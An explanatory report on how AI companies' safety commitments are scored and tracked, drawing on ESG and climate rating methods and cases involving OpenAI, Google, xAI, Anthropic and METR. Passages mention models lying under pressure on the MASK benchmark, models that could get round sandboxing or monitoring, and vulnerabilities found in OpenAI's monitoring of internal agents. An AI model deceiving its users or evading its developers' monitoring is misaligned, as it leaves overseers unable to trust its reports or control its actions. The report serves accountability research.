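2. Set the evidence rule. Scorers may accept only the company's own documents, or also news reports, court records and answers to a questionnaire. They also need a cut-off date.
3. Mark each question. Two people should do this separately, and each should note the passage that decided the mark.
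4. Settle the disagreements, and write down the reasoning so that the next company gets the same treatment.
5. Add up the marks, which means deciding how much each question counts.

### What three climate schemes count

Pension funds and other investors set up the Transition Pathway Initiative in 2017. Its researchers, based at the London School of Economics, ask yes-or-no questions about how a company manages climate risk, such as whether it has set emissions targets. The answers determine the company's level, and it generally has to pass every question at one level before it can reach the next. In a separate assessment, the researchers compare the company's emissions intensity with what its industry would need to achieve under the Paris Agreement.

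Climate Action 100+ is a group of investors that presses the largest corporate emitters to change. Its benchmark covers topics such as targets, capital spending, lobbying and board oversight. It splits each topic into smaller questions and rates each company as meeting all, some or none of the criteria.

The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, from the research group NewClimate Institute, rates a company's transparency separately from the integrity of its plans. A company that clearly explains that its net-zero plan relies on buying offsets can score well on transparency and badly on integrity.

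The way a scheme combines its marks affects how clearly the score shows that a company has dropped a practice. A company on the top level of the Transition Pathway Initiative's ladder can fall several levels if it abandons one basic practice, but it would lose only one mark in a scheme that totals them.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

Commercial ESG rating agencies work in a similar way, with many more indicators, and their results often conflict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 firms in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. At 0.54, one agency's rating accounts for less than a third of the variation in another's. Credit ratings, which agencies agree should measure the chance that a borrower defaults, correlate at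 0.99.

ESG raters agreed least on governance, with an average agreement of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for the environment. Governance is the part of ESG most like AI safety policy because it covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

To find out why the agencies disagreed, the study sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined its categories into a rating. It then separated three sources of disagreement:

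| Source | What differs | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Two agencies judge the same subject by different indicators | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, the other by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency covers a subject that another leaves out | Lobbying | 38% |
| Weights | Two agencies give the same subject different importance | Labour practices count for more than lobbying at one agency | 6% |

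The agencies would have disagreed almost as much even if they had agreed on every weight, although arguments about scorecards are often about weights. The exact share of disagreement from each source depends on how the researchers grouped the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. They got similar results with a grouping from an accounting standards body and with data from 2017.

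Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a firm that scored well with an agency in one category was more likely to score well with that agency in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the firm and category being scored. An agency's general opinion of a firm apparently influences scores that should depend only on the evidence for each category.

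### From eight White House commitments to 30 questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments: the original seven, eight more that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment that included "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children" became four indicators.

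The researchers counted as evidence only what a company had itself made public by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read each company's main documents, used an AI search service to look for more, and checked the pages it returned. A company got the mark if this process found public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

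The rule let companies control their own scores, which the researchers considered fair. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledged that a company might have kept the others without disclosing it.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each mark. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people awarding marks at random, at the study's average rate of 53%, would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though the researchers call it substantial. The 117 disagreements average about seven of the 30 marks for each company, while OpenAI finished one mark ahead of Anthropic.

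The scorers disagreed mainly because the commitments were vaguely worded, and they wrote more specific criteria as they went along. For instance, a company had "empowered" its trust and safety team only if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this criterion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. Scores also varied a good deal by commitment:

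| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and proof of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

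The two figures for weight security come from an inconsistency in the study. Its summary gives an average of 17% and lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero. In the full grid, Palantir has all three marks, which accounts for the whole difference and raises the average to 22.9%. The overall average of 53.3% also includes those marks, so the study's two best-known numbers, 53% and 17%, rest on different marks for the same company. Weight security was the weakest commitment either way. Readers can find the problem only because the study includes every mark with its justification.

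The highest average, for watermarking, also needs a correction, because companies that made no audio or image models received all four watermarking marks by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 marks this way, and without those indicators it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. A company with no such models that had done nothing else would have scored 13.3%, the same as Apple. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the watermarking average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment.

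Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment divided into more indicators carries more weight. Public reporting, with seven indicators, makes up 23% of the total, and rewards for reporting flaws make up 7%. If each commitment counted equally, the average score would fall from 53% to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership itself could earn a company two of the four marks for information sharing, which accounts for some of the gap. Those two marks are worth only 6.7 percentage points, so most of the gap must have other causes. One possible cause is that larger companies publish more.

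### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and other research. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) returned.

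Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. For each domain, a reviewer read the evidence on all its indicators, decided how much each should count, and gave the company a single grade, rather than grading the 37 indicators separately. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It uses the US grade scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0.

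| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
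| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in the new edition because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. One sentence in the new edition still gives it a C+.

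The most important finding for tracking is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost". One said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it. Reviewers also objected that the frameworks don't require companies to apply them strictly when competitors have no similar practices.

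This finding came from the reviewers' written comments, and none of the 37 indicators measures whether a company has weakened an earlier promise. The changes described earlier in this report support the finding for Anthropic. For OpenAI, "weakened" is accurate but "abandoned" is not, because its 2025 framework kept the promise to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified safeguards. For Google DeepMind and Meta, a tracker would need to compare the old and new wording before choosing a label.

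Some of the index's publicity goes further than its findings. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index quotes one of the reviewers, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies are now "planning to release" new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". But a company that stops promising to pause has not announced a plan to release unsafe models.

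### Who sets the questions

The institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the prominent researchers on its panel share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

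These views influence the questions. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy position and still keep all its own promises. Another indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey. The institute also gives existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its own domain. It says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this subject.

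Based on the published grades, removing the existential safety domain would raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B-, while Mistral would still have an F. The institute's choice to include that domain lowers the leading companies' grades, but it doesn't explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source work. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. It said it is also risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

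The objection is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from disabling its safeguards through fine-tuning, and a company that publishes its weights can do little to stop that. But publishing weights doesn't explain an F in five of the six domains. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy whether or not it publishes its weights. Mistral also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and has not done so. Meta's framework lists open release as one of the kinds of deployment it covers, so publishing weights doesn't prevent a company from writing one.

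The index and the White House study also measure some subjects quite differently, as the ESG agencies do. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them. They gave Meta the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. One of the institute's reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Both judgements can be right, because the first was about what Meta had set up and the second was about what happened to children.

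### Undisclosed or undone

A zero in a scheme based on public evidence can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but did not disclose it. The security of model weights is the clearest example, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues scored weight security anyway and gave ten or eleven of the 16 companies zero, while the Future of Life Institute left out investment in protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it.

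A zero for lack of public evidence may be wrong about an individual company, but leaving security out of the rubric means that a company with terrible security loses no points. A third mark, for "no public evidence", would at least distinguish a company that says it has no insider-threat programme from one that says nothing. It would also match the label "impossible to verify" in a database. Some of the zeros arose because several signatories largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

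xAI's results show how hard it can be to separate conduct from silence. Its score fell from 1.17 in December 2025 to 0.65 in July 2026, and it didn't return the survey, which it had done for the previous edition. Some of the fall surely reflects conduct, because reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale. But the score doesn't show how much of the fall came from the missing answers.

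### Marks for publishing

Companies can raise their scores by writing more. OpenAI missed two of its 30 marks in the White House study because it hadn't reported its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses to the scorers' satisfaction. It could have earned both marks by publishing a page of text, without changing the model or its safeguards.

In a few cases, a company got credit for keeping one promise because it had made another. Anthropic, for example, got the mark for an insider-threat programme because its Responsible Scaling Policy included one in its security standard. The policy is reasonable evidence that the programme existed, but a company that wrote the same policy and never set up the programme would have got the same mark.

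Some scorers check what companies say about themselves. Salesforce claimed credit for a scheme that pays outsiders to find security flaws, but Wang and colleagues refused the mark because the company didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. The Future of Life Institute uses three separate indicators for whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Meta did reasonably well on the second, but reviewers marked it down on the third for actively enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

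That design is the closest AI equivalent of the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor's separate marks for transparency and integrity. But the institute combines the three whistleblowing indicators and a fourth indicator into one governance grade, so the distinction appears only in the comments and evidence sheets.

### A score on one date

A score describes a company on a particular day, but readers tend to quote it long afterwards. The White House study appeared in 2025 with evidence from 2024. It recommended, as a good example for other companies, a web page where Anthropic listed the actions it had taken on each of its voluntary commitments. Anthropic removed the White House commitments in early 2025, apparently from this same page, so the example was out of date before most people read about it.

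The AI Safety Index has a shorter delay, but it still missed a change. The evidence sheets that reviewers received on 3 June 2026 described version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.3 had come out on 26 May. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, the day after Axios reported the results. The grades also predate OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as a "Critical" model and Anthropic's pause on new releases in November. Anyone who quotes the grades in December 2026 should give the cut-off date.

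Repeating the exercise helps if the questions and the scorers stay the same. The institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. Even so, in 2026 it added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and went from eight reviewers to seven, six of whom had served before. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a change in score comes from the company and how much from the panel.

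### How a total hides a loss

The grades for Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the July 2026 edition show how much a stable total can conceal:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ |
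| Overall score | 2.67 | 2.66 |

Between the two editions, scores fell in two domains and rose in four, and the total changed by a hundredth of a point. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks went up even though it dropped its general pledge to pause, which was part of a policy that domain covers.

The higher grade may be justified. The domain has four indicators, which measure how well a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Anthropic's new policy added regular Risk Reports and some outside review, and reviewers praised its detail. A framework can improve on all four indicators while the company withdraws the promise that people cared about most. But a reader who looked only at the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

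A total score can hide a dropped commitment. Suppose a company meets 25 of 30 yes-or-no indicators, as OpenAI did in the White House study, and so scores 83.3%. A year later it stops having outsiders test its models before release, and nothing else changes. It now meets 24 and scores 80.0%. That 3.3-point fall looks like noise, particularly in a study where the scorers at first disagreed on about seven marks per company. If the company also starts publishing a list of its models' limitations that year, it meets 25 indicators again and its score doesn't change.

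| | Year 1 | Year 2, one practice dropped | Year 2, one dropped and one added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators met | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Score | 83.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Indicators lost since year 1 | – | 1: outside testing | 1: outside testing |
| Indicators gained since year 1 | – | 0 | 1: list of limitations |

Giving important indicators more weight would help only a little. If outside testing counted for three marks instead of one, dropping it would lower the company's score from 27 out of 32 (84%) to 24 out of 32 (75%). That drop is easier to notice, but the company could still make up the points on other indicators. The last two rows of the table avoid this problem by listing losses and gains separately and by name.

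### Scoring each promise against its own earlier wording

Listing the lost indicators shows when a company stops a practice altogether, but not when it weakens a promise without removing it. When Anthropic doubled the interval between its full model evaluations in 2024, an indicator for whether the company evaluates its models on a regular schedule would have been "yes" before and after. The indicators in the White House study come from the government's text, so they can't show changes in a company's own policy unless the company falls below the government's standard.

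To catch these changes, scorers can use the company's earlier promise as the indicator:

1. Take each promise in the first version of the policy and quote it in full.
2. Find the matching words in the new version, if there are any.
3. Mark the promise as unchanged, stronger, weaker, moved to another document or gone. These are close to the categories that Zhu used to trace commitments between versions.
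4. Apply the situation test for material changes to every promise marked weaker or gone, and record the situation.
5. Publish the weakened and lost promises as a list, and don't subtract the gains from it.

Under this method, Anthropic's pledge to pause would have changed from "present" to "gone" in February 2026, whatever the company added elsewhere. OpenAI's 2023 promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models would have been marked "weaker" in 2025. Both results would be reported separately, alongside the companies' overall grades.

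Scorers should avoid turning the list back into a percentage. A company that kept 24 of its 25 earlier promises would have a retention rate of 96%, which sounds excellent even if the one it dropped was the promise to pause.

Scorers need to compare each new version of a commitment with both the previous version and the first. If a company promises to test its models every three months, then every four, then every five, then every six, a scorer who compares only consecutive versions will record three small changes and miss that the interval has doubled.

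This method favors companies that promise little, because a company can lose only commitments it has made. DeepSeek has no published safety framework, so it would have a clean record, while Anthropic would have a long list of lost commitments, partly because it has published so many detailed ones. If this list were the only score, a company would do best by promising nothing. An ordinary rubric corrects for this by giving DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks, so readers need both results.

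## When the wording stays the same but the practice does not

A company can weaken a promise without editing it. It can interpret the text more narrowly than outsiders did, skip a step that the text requires, or declare that a model hasn't reached the threshold at which the text applies. Software that compares snapshots of the text won't detect these changes, and anyone who scores a promise against its earlier wording will mark it "unchanged".

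Narrow readings are the hardest to judge, because every rule needs some interpretation and an honest company may discover a gap in its own text. Here, "reinterpretation" means applying an unchanged commitment under a less demanding reading that the company hadn't published before the commitment came due. If a company publishes its reading in March and a model triggers the rule in June, outsiders have three months to object. If the reading first appears in the launch documents of the model that benefits from it, they can't object in time. A reinterpretation is a breach if the original wording doesn't support it. If the wording allows both readings, the company's conduct has to satisfy both.

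### Rebaselining in climate accounts

One way to meet a climate target on paper is to move the baseline. Suppose a manufacturer emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2015, 120,000 in 2018 and 108,000 in 2025. Its emissions have risen by 8% since 2015 but fallen by 10% since 2018. If it promised a cut "from our base year" and gave the year only in a data table, it can switch the base year from 2015 to 2018 and report a cut without changing the wording of the promise.

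A company can also change what a commitment covers, without changing its wording, by redrawing the company's boundaries. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an emissions accounting standard, lets a company count emissions by its share of ownership or by control. A company that owns 40% of a refinery run by a partner reports 40% of the refinery's emissions under the ownership method, and none if it counts only what it operates.

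A company can also lower its reported emissions by selling a polluting unit that keeps running. If one coal plant emits 60,000 of a firm's 100,000 tonnes, selling it cuts the firm's reported emissions by 60%. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, companies are therefore supposed to recalculate the baseline after a significant sale. The firm's baseline becomes 40,000 tonnes and its reported cut becomes zero. But a company can change its baseline to mislead, so outsiders need the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change to judge whether it is a legitimate correction.

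In 2021, for example, Shell sold its stake in the Umuechem oil field in Nigeria, which moved the field's emissions off Shell's books. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group, reported in 2022 that satellites had detected a surge in gas flaring there after the sale.

A company that buys offsets pays for emissions cuts elsewhere and subtracts them from its own total. A firm that emits 100,000 tonnes and buys credits for 50,000 reports net emissions of 50,000, but the credits may represent cuts that would have happened anyway. The 633 firms that achieved their 2020 targets did so according to their own reports to CDP, so some may have relied on methods like these.

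### OpenAI and the missing safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, in the passage that The Decoder reproduces, sets three requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI must secure the model, guard against misuse before releasing it, and have safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means the model itself acts against its developers' intentions.

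On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's hacking benchmarks. In one of them, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded on X, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

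In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Much further down, it disclosed that it monitored models used inside the company only after the fact, which could not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". OpenAI added that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work on long tasks without supervision.

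The framework does use the phrase "in conjunction with", but in a sentence explaining the danger. A model that combined such autonomy with the ability to get round OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The requirement itself has no such condition. According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

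OpenAI's reading has some support, since the stated reason for the safeguards depends on autonomy. But a rule that depends on two capabilities needs a test for each, and OpenAI wrote that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. In the same document, it also applied a different standard of proof to each capability. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence yet that the model had it. If it had applied the first standard to both, the safeguards would probably have been required.

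The results of the outside tests described in the card were mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. Irregular, a security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

By its own admission, OpenAI missed this commitment as written. If we accept OpenAI's account of what it meant, the commitment should be labelled "impossible to verify", because nobody had a good test of the second capability. Neither reading supports "kept". OpenAI deserves credit for the disclosure, without which outsiders would have had little evidence. It also promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. Until it publishes one, the current wording remains in force, even though OpenAI says it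 doesn't express what the company meant.

### Google and the updated Deep Think

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as Gallagher quotes it. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

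The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson said that Google had run further safety tests, which confirmed that the model was "safe to launch". Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on it all along. If so, users had access to a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it.

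Even if the first reply is accurate, it doesn't settle the matter, because the quoted rule depends on what an update can do, whichever model it runs on. But the benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they look. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles and doesn't measure dangerous abilities. A special reasoning mode would also be expected to beat the ordinary model, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison.

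The second reply matters more. The quoted rule requires Google to evaluate but not to publish the results, so Google kept this promise if it ran suitable tests before 12 February. A dated report on those tests would show whether it did. Without one, a tracker should label the promise "impossible to verify". The claim about the unannounced model is based on timing, so a tracker should record it as an inference.

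### xAI and the honesty test

MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model lies. To separate lies from honest mistakes, it first establishes what the model believes by asking neutrally, then pressures the model to say something else. In August 2025 xAI published a version of its safety framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

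xAI replied that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. The argument isn't absurd, because few programmers ask a coding tool for its opinions under pressure. But Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding tools do. Such a model also reports on its own work, for instance on whether a program passed its tests, and a user who can't trust those reports may not notice a serious fault. The timing counts against xAI as well. It presumably knew that a coding model was about to come out when it published the limit, and could have written the exception into the text.

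Of the three companies, xAI has the clearest breach, because its rule contained a number, others can run the test, and the score is public. If the August text was as firm as Gallagher describes, the commitment counts as "missed".

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the share of lies.) A result that close to the line says little about which side the model is really on. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives a score of 49% a margin of about three percentage points either way. A careful framework would require a model to pass by more than the margin of error, and would say which models the test covers.

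### Evidence that can settle a dispute

The OpenAI dispute centered on a passage in the company's system card. System cards are useful because they have dates, name a particular model and often include results the company would rather not stress. Trackers should read them to the end and compare each safeguard with the one the framework requires. System cards can't help when a company releases an update without a new card, as with Deep Think.

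The company chooses the evidence in a Risk Report too. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, using some non-public material, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release supported that conclusion. Trackers therefore need separate entries for a company's conclusion and its evidence, since the conclusion can be right even when the evidence given for it is inadequate.

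Outside reviewers can see what companies don't publish, if the terms allow it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that might act against their developers. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge how far to trust a review they can't check.

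Employees may be the only source of evidence that a company skipped or rushed a step, since doing so leaves no public document. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff said the company had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Such accounts are hard to check, and some come from people with a grievance, but trackers can use them to decide which questions to ask.

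Staff can also describe the pressure behind a judgement. Holden Karnofsky said Anthropic's old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

### METR's assessments of Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, which outsiders can't measure. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version, which METR saw, differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we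 do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, the date the report covered, was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

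METR therefore criticizes Anthropic for leaving out its own doubt, not for lying. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, but the doubt mattered because other promises depend on this threshold. Readers also learned of the doubt late, as METR published its review 113 days after the date that the August report covered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, already thought a one-month gap between that date and the report was quite long at the current pace.

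The review was part of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

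Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out two qualifications. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

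The benchmark evidence is sensitive to how METR analysed it:

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's composite benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The choice of baseline matters here, as it does in climate accounts. METR said one way it could be wrong was if Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

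Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. It removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

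How much to trust that judgement depends partly on METR's independence. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, but because it disclosed the change, a tracker can at least record the question as unresolved.

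METR's reviews are done under very different terms, so a tracker should record each review's terms along with its verdict. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used the model through Anthropic's servers, along with a questionnaire and an interview.

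| METR's work in autumn 2026 | Based on | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report on misalignment | Internal report only | Veto and redaction; it used neither |
| Review of the August report on automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction |
| Assessment of acceleration | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction; it removed most of the key evidence |
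| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Use of the model, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and editing, with METR's final approval |

METR also examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found vulnerabilities in the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, Bot Mutiny reported. More than five months earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring fell short of its standard for internal deployment. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

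### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Only the day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The sequence, much of it from Zinner's comparison of Anthropic's filings, ran as follows:

| Date | Where | Anthropic's position |
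|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 1 September | System card for Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends |
| 26 October | Prospectus for its share sale | It may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It has failed to notice one in time before; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
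| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two entries can both be true, because the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, and Anthropic thought it was not close.

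The other way concerns the company's pace across all its models. Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic based its determination on its general pace and the models it expects to build, not on its observations of existing models.

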